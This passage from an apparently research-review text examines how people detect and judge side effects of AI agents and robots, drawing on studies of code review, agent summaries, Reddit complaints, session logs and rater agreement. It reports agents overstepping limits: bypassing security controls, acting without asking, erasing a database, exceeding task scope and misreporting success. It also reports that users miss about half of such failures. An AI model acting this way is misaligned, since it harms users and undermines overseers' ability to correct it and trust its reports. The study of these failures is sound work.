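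The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had fared. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves (just over 91% of cases), but the checks were more often decisive in the second. Feedback probably contributed, since several participants said learning of a failure had made them more suspicious. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice could also explain the gain.

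A visible failure may have a similar effect, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This resembles the betting experiment with the robot arm, in which one success restored much of the confidence lost after a failure. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

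### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they left a silent defect unrepaired. Their average confidence was only slightly higher after successes than after failures (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). A designer who tried to improve an agent's training data by discarding every judgment with a confidence of 3 or less would still keep 34 of the 43 failures.

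Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the ones they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on that one. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and people who have just found a hidden defect have good reason to think they were thorough. The comparison also works only within one person's ratings, so an agent would need several answers from the same user before it could interpret a new one.

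Time on the task has the same weakness. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they succeeded and 5.8 when they did not, but the longer time includes repairing the code.

### How far a silent defect resembles a side effect

A silent defect is an error, because the code fails one of its requirements. As with a side effect, the agent appears to have finished successfully and nothing prompts the user to look further. Some of these defects would also cause harm elsewhere. For example, gym software that ignored refunds would overcharge members.

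A side effect should be harder to find than the defect in this experiment, for two reasons. The participants could compare the code with a list of requirements, but nobody writes down everything an agent should leave alone. They also knew where to look, because the defect was in the function they were responsible for. If the agent had deleted a file in another folder, checking that function more thoroughly would not have revealed it.

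Many side effects, however, are obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. An extra file, for example, appears in the folder under its own name. The timetable defect was harder to spot, because the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", and a person could read that line several times without seeing the problem.

The 45% detection rate therefore can't serve as an estimate for side effects in general, and the range from 8% to 75% is a reason not to use any single figure. The way people missed the defects should generalize more reliably. They relied on a reassuring signal and ran checks that could not have exposed the problem.

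### Changing how an agent displays its work

A clearer account of what the agent did might help people notice more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web on a person's behalf and lists its steps beside screenshots.

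In the first, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. These assumptions led to errors in the answer, but they resemble an unannounced file in that the agent settled a matter the user never raised.

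The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was used with a different set of tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of steps may encourage this, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

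The researchers then added the checklist to the full record of steps and compared this new display with the old one. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
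| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Its small advantage in overall accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants wrongly rejected with the old display. It may have saved about 40 seconds per error caught, although the confidence interval includes zero.

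With the new display, confidence rose by 1.2 points among people who had missed an error, more than among those who had caught one. The people who missed an error were then more confident, on average, than the people who caught one. The size of the 1.2-point increase is very uncertain, because the lower end of its confidence interval is barely above zero. The checklist is a plausible cause. Its ticks followed the agent's own account, so when the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

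Detection in daily use is probably lower than 54%. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, had about five minutes for each and could search the web. Several said they would not go to so much trouble at home. The agent in this last study ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the agent's overall error rate doesn't affect the results, but a stronger model may make errors that are harder to spot.

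### When nobody complains

The students who objected to the email, the developers who rejected surplus work and the people who refused the public post were all judging something they could see. But in the two supervision studies, people who were supposed to look for problems missed about half of them. So a user who doesn't complain about an extra file may have accepted it or never seen it, and an agent that learns from corrections counts both as acceptance.

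Asking users how sure they are would not separate the two cases. Programmers who left a defect in place were almost as confident as those who removed it, and the better display increased confidence but not detection. Asking users whether they feel in control would not help either. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems, with no reliable difference between them, although those who wrote their own rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions each than those who were asked about everything.

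The combined picture draws on different people judging different things, but a single experiment could test it directly. An agent would leave an unwanted file during an ordinary task, and the researchers would first record which participants noticed it. They would then show the file to all the participants and ask how serious it was and whether they would let the agent do it again. Pochampally and colleagues came close to this design with the schedule file. If they had also shown it to the 12 students who did not mention it, we would know how many of them had seen it and did not mind.

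## Reports from people who use deployed agents

In an experiment, researchers choose which side effect people encounter, such as an extra file or a crushed bag of crisps. People who use agents every day encounter whatever side effects the agents cause, in their own files, and bear the consequences themselves. Researchers can learn from their complaints about kinds of side effect that nobody thought to test. But complaints are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs, because people write only about effects that they notice and that bother them enough to report.

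### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had found 120 that described a failure, 15 from each community, and sorted the failures into categories. They then had a language model search larger samples for failures that fitted none of these categories, and used the results to add six more, for a total of 23.

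The researchers used the same model to label the whole collection. The model found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the collection. To test the model, two researchers labelled 95 posts themselves. On average across the categories, 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures that the researchers found. That share ranged from 62% to 100% by category, so one category could look up to 1.6 times as common as another that people mentioned equally often. The model had already tagged most of the 95 posts, so it may have missed a larger share of failures in the whole collection.

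### Which complaints concern side effects

Mittal and colleagues count any departure from how the user expected the agent to carry out a task. Their categories therefore include flattery and false reports of success, which are not usually side effects. Eight of the categories at least partly fit the definition of a side effect.

| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
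| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 163 | 2.5% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Started unneeded sub-agents or gave them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

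Running on without progress is the hardest category to classify. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent "thinks" for half an hour, changes no files and uses up its owner's allowance for the day. The unfinished task is an error, and the lost allowance is a side effect. The table contains 1,722 instances, or 26% of the total, without this category and 41% with it.

Even the 26% is a rough estimate. Some actions that agents took without asking were probably steps the user wanted but expected to approve, like the email in the student experiment. The count also leaves out side effects listed under other headings, because the researchers sorted failures by the expectation the agent violated, not by the damage it did. In one scenario based on real posts, a user asks an agent to stop creating two kinds of notification, and it erases an entire live database. This illustrates departing from an agreed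 plan (11.5% of instances). In another, an agent told to fix two errors and leave everything else alone rewrites much of the project, which illustrates ignoring an instruction (13.0%). The published figures don't show how many of the 1,626 instances in these two categories caused such damage.

### Frequent complaints and frequent experiences

The researchers used Reddit to find as many kinds of failure as possible, and the survey of 73 experienced users to estimate how common each kind was. The users' answers to the written scenarios produced 365 evaluations, 14 to 17 for each category.

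How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of people who had experienced it, with a correlation of 0.03 across the 23 categories. Of the 17 people asked, 15 had seen an agent give in to a user who was wrong, yet this made up only 1.4% of the Reddit instances. Exposed information made up a larger share, 2.5%, but only 1 of the 14 people asked had experienced it.

This result could arise if people post about some side effects more readily than others. Suppose agents leave an unwanted file 1,000 times and erase a database 10 times. If users notice half of the files and post about 1% of those, the files lead to five posts. If users notice every erased database and post about half of them, the databases also lead to five posts, although erasures are a hundred times rarer.

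About 4.4% of posts in the ClaudeAI community described a failure, compared with 1.2% in LocalLLaMA, where many people run smaller models on their own machines. This doesn't show that Claude fails more often, because the communities discuss different things. Complaints about agents that kept running without making progress were most common among people who host their own models.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because when one category's share of complaints falls, the combined share of the others must rise, even if people complain about them no more often than before. The share about ignored instructions, plans and procedures fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months, while the share about wasted resources and badly timed stopping rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions, so people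 give them longer tasks, which offer more opportunity for waste.

### What people could remember

Before seeing any scenarios, participants recalled failures from only 14 of the 23 categories. The number of people who recalled a category was unrelated to the share who later said they had experienced it (a correlation of −0.06). Mittal and colleagues attribute both results to forgetting.

The design exaggerates this forgetting. Participants described one occasion, so somebody who remembered ten kinds of failure could still report only one or two. If each of the 36 people who described a relevant failure had named one category at random, with all 23 equally likely, the expected number of categories covered would be

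23 × (1 − (22/23)³⁶) ≈ 18

so even people with perfect memories would have left out about five. Forgetting may explain some of the gap between 18 and 14, but so would the fact that some failures are more common or make better stories. A fairer test would ask participants to list every failure they could remember before reading the scenarios.

The correlation is also imprecise. With 23 categories, a result of −0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.46 to 0.36. Many categories received at most a few answers, so one extra anecdote could change a category's rank a lot. The study gives good reason not to treat the number of anecdotes as a measure of frequency, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

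### Failures nobody noticed

Even scenarios can't reveal failures that people never noticed. Only 5 of 17 participants said an agent had bypassed a security control, but an agent can do this in the background, so some of the other 12 may not have noticed it. Participants tended to report more experience with the categories of failure they considered easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46), as we would expect if some failures go unseen.

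How much this lowers the figures depends on how often each failure occurs. Suppose a user has a 45% chance of noticing each occurrence, the detection rate for silent defects among the programmers in the code experiment. After one occurrence, 45% of users would know about the problem. After five independent ones, the share would be

1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.95

Asking people whether they have ever experienced a failure works reasonably well for frequent failures but badly for rare ones. It also works badly if the chances of noticing each failure are not independent. For example, a user who never opens a certain folder will miss all the unwanted files in it, however many there are.

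### Severity and expected noticeability

These are the study's estimates for the categories that differed significantly from the rest in severity:

| Failure | Severity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Bypassing a security control | 4.24 |
| Exposing information | 4.14 |
| Stopping before the task is finished | 2.35 |
| Asking for confirmation unnecessarily | 1.93 |
| Misstating which tools it has | 1.83 |

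If ratings within a category had a standard deviation of about 1.2, similar to those in the 2021 surveys, an average of 16 ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.6. The ratings are therefore too imprecise to rank a bypassed control above exposed information, but the gap between either of these and a needless question is far too large to be due to chance. Complaints about needless questions were also much rarer on Reddit than complaints about consequential actions taken without asking (81 instances versus 276). An agent that is unsure whether to delete something should usually ask, although a single rating for the whole category doesn't show how annoying repeated questions would become over a day.

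The wording of the survey may have widened the gap. The researchers kept the name of the failure out of the scenarios, but showed participants each scenario on a card with the category's name and definition. "Security circumvention" sounds more alarming than "over-escalation" even before one reads what happened.

The researchers single out only bypassing a security control as a strong deterrent to delegating again, with an estimated willingness of 2.14. They report no such effect for exposed information, despite its similar severity. Tolerance may depend on something besides severity, or the sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

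Participants expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and expected ease of noticing was −0.61, though with so few categories the true value probably lies between about −0.26 and −0.82. The severe failures that people expected to miss included bypassing controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and using sub-agents improperly.

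Mittal and colleagues take this as evidence that failures seem worse when they are less visible. They may be right, but the pattern could also arise because some severe failures tend to happen out of sight. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the agent delete the same file either in plain view or in a background process and comparing the severity ratings.

Experience may also explain part of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice, so a category of failure that many people had experienced would score lower on severity and higher on noticeability for that reason alone. This effect is too small to explain the whole correlation. The share of people with experience ranged from 7% to 88% across categories. By the study's estimates, that difference would change a category's average severity by about 0.5 to 0.7 points,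 but the averages differed by as much as 2.4 points.

The ratings of noticeability are also opinions, not detection rates. People who had not met the failure guessed how easily they would notice it, while people who had met it rated how easy their latest case had been to notice. Those with experience gave ratings 0.48 points higher than people who had not met the failure but thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people can only rate cases they noticed.

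If the expectations are roughly right, an agent that learns from complaints would get the least feedback about the effects people consider most serious.

### Why experience makes a failure seem milder

Participants said they had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 evaluations. In another 114 they had not experienced it but considered it plausible, and in 64 they thought it would not happen in their work. Compared with failures they had experienced, participants rated plausible ones 0.60 points more severe and implausible ones 0.84 points more severe. They were also less willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points for plausible failures and 0.98 points for implausible ones.

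Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. They also suggest that the failure is less serious for experienced users because they have practical remedies.

However, the two groups rated different things. People with experience rated their own most recent case, while the others read a scenario and imagined that type of failure happening to them. Someone who had just read about the erased database would probably give a higher rating than someone remembering an agent that skipped a test. A person's most recent case is also likely to be mild, because mild versions of a failure presumably happen more often than disasters. The researchers could have checked this by asking people with experience to rate the scenario as well.

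The choice of participants may add to the difference. The researchers recruited people who already used agents, most of them very often (the average frequency of use was 4.73 on a five-point scale). The survey would therefore miss anyone who had given up on agents after losing a database.

For a learned penalty, this gap matters most when few raters have experienced the side effect. Thirteen of the 14 people who rated exposed information had never encountered it, so its rating of 4.14 is based almost entirely on imagination. If the average gap applied to this category, people who had experienced it would rate it about 3.4 to 3.6. But a designer shouldn't simply make that correction, because people who have experienced a rare and potentially disastrous effect may mostly have met mild versions of it, and their rating would be too low for the worst cases.

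### Slight failures that waste the agent's work

A low severity rating doesn't always mean that the participant could use the agent's work. One participant quoted in the study found that an agent had changed more than the task required, so they discarded everything it had done and made the intended fix by hand. They called the failure "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate similar work again. Another stopped an agent that was over-engineering a change and didn't use the result, but called the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again.

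Both could undo the damage easily because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. They may have rated how bad things were after they recovered, without counting the work of recovering. If discarding the agent's changes and redoing the fix takes 30 minutes, the side effect has taken up 30 minutes of the user's time, even if the user calls it slight. An agent that weighs side effects against time saved should count this repair time, and could estimate it by recording how long people spend on repairs.

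Side effects can also create extra work after the repair. The first participant now reviews every change before accepting it, and the second sets time limits and requires approval before the agent expands a task. Their willingness to delegate again therefore shows that they tolerate an agent they supervise closely, not that they would accept the same behaviour from an unsupervised one. Two quotations can't show how common this is, but in the complaint behind the paper's title, a user similarly describes "babysitting" an agent for longer than the work would have taken without it.

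Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy described by people who had experienced a failure, making up 36% of the total. When an agent had exceeded its authority, people tended to restrict its permissions. Like the protective sheet in the 2021 survey, this limits what the agent can damage without changing how it makes decisions. Participants who only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to propose better instructions or checking the work by hand. Surveys of people who have never experienced a side effect may therefore overstate how many would restrict the agent in practice.

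### Objections in session logs

Logs of real work don't depend on what people remember or choose to post. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, then made a second pass to remove claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Researchers checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

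Actions beyond the stated scope, the category closest to side effects, appeared in 10.2% of the episodes. That is about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. Reddit posts can't provide such a rate because nobody knows how many sessions went unreported. The most common problem, at 38.3%, was violating an explicit constraint. This category also includes some side effects, since it ranges from ignored style preferences to unauthorized destructive commands.

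According to Tang and colleagues, 90.5% of the episodes made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, but did not irreversibly damage a system. This supports the impression from the survey that most failures are repairable, but the exact share is uncertain. The language model that rated the damage matched the agreed judgment of two experts in only 64 of 100 test cases, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in 71.

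Only 9.3% of the episodes have a resolution in the logs, and 91.5% of those resolutions required the user to correct the agent explicitly. An agent learning from the logs would therefore usually have a record of the user's objection but not of what finally satisfied them.

Developers' silence is even harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues exclude cases in which a developer rejected the agent's work without comment or edited the code directly, and such cases may be common. One of their two sources, *SWE-chat* (2026), links agent sessions to the code developers eventually kept, and they report that only 44% of the agent-written code in it survived into the final version. Developers remove code for many reasons, including a change of plan, so the other 56% doesn't measure disapproval, but some of it was probably unwanted work that people deleted without complaint.

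Logs are also subject to selection bias. The developers in *SWE-chat* work on public projects and chose to install a tool that records their sessions. People who handle confidential data would be less likely to install one, and exposed information matters most to them.

### A public repository of side effects

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar created Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* repository to give researchers realistic examples instead of simple simulated worlds. It has seven entries.

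| What happened | Date | Did the agent complete its task? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot vacuum spread dog faeces around a room | 2016 and 2019 | Yes |
| A robot vacuum caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor | 2015 | No |
| A robot vacuum chipped paint from the bottom of doors | 2016 | Yes |
| Self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move | 2018 | Only after the driver took over |
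| Lane-keeping systems swerved left and right to locate the car | 2018 | Yes |
| Alexa ordered doll's houses after hearing a request on television | 2017 | Other functions were unaffected |
| Facebook's software wrongly blocked small businesses' advertisements | 2020 | Not recorded |

The entries at Oregon State University also give the type of product, the location, the contributor and usually a link to the original source. Not all of them are strictly side effects. Cars that can't get past seagulls are failing at navigation, and software that blocks legitimate advertisements is making screening errors. The dog faeces and the chipped paint are much clearer examples, because the robots completed their cleaning cycles.

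Anyone can submit a case through an online form, based on personal experience, a published paper or a news report. Oregon State University says the repository's team reviews each case before adding it, but gives no criteria for accepting one. Saisubramanian contributed six of the seven entries and Kamar the other, so the list mostly reflects what two researchers came across, usually in the news, rather than what robot owners reported.

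The entries leave out most of the information needed to set a penalty. They have no field for severity, frequency or reversibility, which are three of the seven properties Saisubramanian and colleagues use to classify side effects. They also don't record how the owner reacted. For example, the entry on the vacuum says that it chipped the doors, but not whether the owner kept using it or would have accepted dirtier edges to keep the paint intact. The repository can help researchers choose what to ask people about, but it contains no human judgments that an agent could learn from.

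It also contains few mild effects, although Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these are more frequent and often overlooked. News outlets report a fire brigade freeing a woman from a vacuum cleaner, but not a damp patch on a wall. Larger collections also miss mild effects if they admit only cases of harm. The AI Incident Database, which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, catalogues harm to individuals and society, so an unwanted schedule file would hardly qualify.

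In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport, because many risks of AI depend on context and may appear only after release. Such a system could collect far more than seven cases, but it would still miss any effect that nobody recognised or thought worth reporting. To find out how often robot vacuums chip paint, researchers would have to inspect the doors in a random sample of homes, including those whose owners have never complained.

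## How far people agree with one another and with themselves

How well an agent can learn a penalty for side effects from human judgments depends on how much people disagree with one another and how much each person's judgments change over time. For example, two owners of a robot vacuum could disagree about whether a chipped door matters, and one of them might change her mind a week later.

People can disagree widely even when their group average is stable, as in Rossi's ratings of household errors. A stable average also doesn't show whether any one person would give the same answer again. Researchers can test whether an average is stable by questioning a new group. To measure agreement, they have to compare different people's judgments of the same effect, and to measure individual consistency, they have to ask the same person again later.

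### The same order with different limits

Suppose three robot owners rank four side effects in the same order but draw the line in different places.

| Side effect, mildest first | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp patch on the wall | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dirt on the rug | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Chipped paint on a door | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Broken vase | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

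A study that asked only for a ranking would report perfect agreement. On acceptability, Ana and Ben agree about three of the four effects, Ben and Chloe about three, and Ana and Chloe about two. The average is

(3/4 + 3/4 + 2/4) / 3 = 2/3

Correcting for chance lowers the agreement further. Cohen's kappa is 0.5 for Ben and Ana, 0.5 for Ben and Chloe, and 0.2 for Ana and Chloe, an average of 0.4.

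A majority vote would produce Ben's answers. A robot that followed it would dirty Ana's rug and make detours to protect paint that Chloe doesn't mind losing. Recruiting more raters would make the majority's limit more certain, but it would still be wrong for Ana and Chloe. Real owners' limits may well differ this much, since the tolerance scores in the 2021 robot survey were almost as spread out as if they had been divided evenly across the scale.

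### Rating a robot's manners

*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) describes MANNERS-DB, a collection of simulated living-room scenes that show a robot among varying numbers of people, children and animals. Online workers provided 15 sets of ratings per scene, judging how appropriate various actions would be from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Manners and side effects overlap when, for example, a robot vacuums beside people who are talking and disturbs their conversation.

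The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes:

ICC = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance between scenes and W is the variance among people rating the same scene. The reliability of an average over k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

These are the results for actions within a circle around the robot:

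| Action | One rater | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Vacuuming | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Carrying big objects | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Picking things up | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Carrying small objects | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Carrying warm food | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Carrying drinks | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Carrying cold food | 0.04 | 0.36 |

For mopping and vacuuming, one person's rating says little about what the next person will answer, but another group's average would probably be similar. (The averages fit the formula with k at about 12, not 15, so the calculation may have left out some ratings.)

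A low ICC doesn't establish that an action is controversial, because ICC also falls when average ratings hardly differ between scenes. Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that serving food and drinks, which has the lowest ICCs, is less intrusive and its appropriateness more ambiguous. But small differences between scenes could also explain the low ICCs. Suppose W is 1 for both vacuuming and carrying drinks, so people disagree equally about each. If B is 0.46 for vacuuming and 0.05 for drinks, the ICCs are 0.32 and 0.05, close to the published ones. This explanation is plausible because the direction in which the robot and the nearest person faced substantially affected ratings of vacuuming but only subtly affected ratings of serving food and drinks. To tell whether an action is controversial, we need the spread of ratings within each scene.

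The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for actions in the circle and 0.851 for actions in a direction marked by an arrow, and treats these as measures of agreement within raters. Alpha measures how closely a set of answers varies together, so it doesn't show that a person would give the same rating again later.

### Labels decided by vote

Data sets for testing AI models usually need one correct answer per item, so their designers have to settle disagreements between labellers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model recognises undesirable instructions, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on. It has 1,140 human labels for the 2,273 actions in its validation set. The researchers acknowledge that desirability is subjective and varies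 between individuals, and they chose each label by a round of voting. Their main text doesn't report how many people voted on each action or how often they split, so we can't tell from the labels how far people agree.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a related test based on science fiction, reports results for answers on which all three voters agreed. Three votes are weak evidence of a consensus. If 70% of people would call an action undesirable, three voters chosen at random will be unanimous with probability

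0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37

When three in ten people disagree with the majority about an action, three voters would still be unanimous more than a third of the time. Keeping only unanimous items also removes the cases that matter most for setting a limit. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the voters, only the damp wall and the broken vase would remain.

Other designers select the raters as well. *RobotEQ* (2026) picked the seven most reliable annotators after a test. For each robot behaviour it took the majority label from three of them, and called in others if all three differed. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) assigned four annotators to each video. It first removed everyone whose agreement with the others fell below the group average, and later excluded actions without a strong consensus. Someone must be below average unless all members of a group agree equally well, so this rule can remove careful people, and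 it treats those with unusual but consistent views as if they were careless. It also used Chinese annotators for videos with Chinese characters to reduce cultural bias, but still filtered out differences among people of the same culture.

Two examples from Sermanet and colleagues show why a vote can't settle every disagreement. Their software generated a rule against touching door handles without adult supervision. This would severely limit most robots, but a healthcare establishment might want it. Two people who disagree about that rule may agree once they know where the robot works. In the other example, an AI model that followed written rules objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers showed this among the model's failures but described it as a moral judgment on which people disagree. More detail about the kitchen would not resolve that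 disagreement. They suggest that rules with very high agreement apply everywhere as a shared basis, and that local groups vote on the rest.

### Reasons for disagreement

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI. Five would replace human workers and five would give personal health advice. Each participant saw the five uses of one kind and said whether each system should be developed and why. The questions were about whole applications, so the answers are only indirect evidence about side effects.

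The published averages imply that 93% of participants favoured developing an AI that improves people's nutrition and 83% favoured one for IT support. Participants were almost evenly divided over an AI lawyer, with 52% in favour, and only 38% wanted an AI elementary school teacher. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the four most divisive uses were all jobs: telemarketer, lawyer, teacher and the official who decides eligibility for government support.

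More than 90% of the explanations about nutrition and IT support weighed costs and benefits. Arguments from a rule or principle, such as the view that human interaction is better, were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). Mun and colleagues suggest that people agree more when they reason in the same way. People's opinions could also shape their reasoning, since those who like a system will naturally explain its benefits. In either case, the difference between weighing costs and applying a rule matters for a penalty on side effects. An owner who dislikes a wet wall because she has to dry it may accept it in return for enough saved time, but one who thinks a robot should never read private letters may not accept any amount of time in return. No exchange rate between privacy and time would then represent her view.

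Most participants could name something that would change their minds, such as frequent wrong diagnoses by a medical adviser. Only about 7% of answers gave no such condition. Some disagreement may therefore come from different assumptions about how well a system works, and a more detailed question would reduce it.

Judgments also varied with who was answering. Women and other participants who weren't men judged less favourably than men, by the equivalent of about 15 percentage points in the share in favour. Frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, and people who knew more about AI ethics were less favourable. Random mistakes would not produce such patterns, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so the weaker associations may be due to chance. The link with frequent use resembles a finding from the survey of agent users, in which people who had experienced a failure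 rated it as less serious.

### Asking the same person again

None of the studies of side effects discussed so far reports asking the same people to judge the same effect again on a later day. The closest evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, three that the researchers expected to be easy and three hard. To make the repeats less obvious, the researchers changed which patient was on the left and the order of the details.

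In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual choice as follows:

| Pair of patients | Answers for the more popular patient | Departures from a person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 13.6% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 12.1% |

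Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the only truly controversial pair had a departure rate of about 10%. The paper's discussion gives a range of 10–15% for controversial pairs, while its abstract gives 10–18%.

These percentages understate how often a repeated question gets a different answer. A person who chooses one patient 86% of the time gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24. After allowing for variation in consistency between people, two answers by the same person to a hard question would differ about 18–22% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

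Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of people's inconsistency. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (for one pair of patients, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. An agent's owner might likewise be least consistent about side effects near the limit of what she tolerates. She would probably always refuse a broken vase, but she might accept a dirty rug on Monday and refuse it on Friday.

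The questions that reveal most about a person's limit are also the ones they answer least consistently, which makes the limit harder for an agent to locate. Active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative questions to ask, can have the same problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone using the method should consider how much people's preferences and responses are likely to vary.

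People who change their answers may be indifferent rather than confused. Ben may find a dirty rug and a longer wait equally bad, in which case the robot can choose either. Indifference is less reassuring when someone else bears the consequences, as the kidney patients would.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a model on each participant's choices and compared the models' predictions. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. The gap is small partly because of the method. Each single-session model was trained on at most 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people used all of each person's sessions. Even for an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

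When people answered the same hard pair twice, they changed their answer 18–22% of the time, whereas two different people would disagree about 40–50% of the time. By this calculation, people's own inconsistency accounts for a little under half of the disagreement between them, and the rest lasted at least the two weeks of the study.

That share may not carry over to side effects. The participants had no stake in the outcome. The researchers also dropped people who gave fewer than 300 answers and sessions with failed attention checks, so an ordinary one-off survey might contain more noise. Choosing between two patients also differs from judging whether a single stain is acceptable.

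### Error or a difference in values

If disagreement is error, a designer should average it out, as the majority votes do. If people really want different things, averaging discards the information that an agent needs to suit its owner. To see what would distinguish the two, write a person's severity rating as

rating = m + a + b + e

where m is the average seriousness of the effect, a is how strict this person is in general, b is how much she minds this effect in particular, and e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Ana, Ben and Chloe could share every value of m and differ only in a. An average over many people leaves only m, which is the right answer if a and b are small.

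Researchers can't separate b from e when each person rates each scene only once, and they can't estimate a unless they record who gave each rating. *StARS* (2026), which predicts individual views of what is appropriate, uses an extension of MANNERS-DB that identifies its 444 annotators. (*GRACE* (2024) gives the number of annotators as 9,238, but this may be a count of responses, since it is about three for each of the 3,000 scenes.) When annotators are identified, researchers can test whether a person's earlier ratings predict her new ones better than the group's average does. If they do, at least part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

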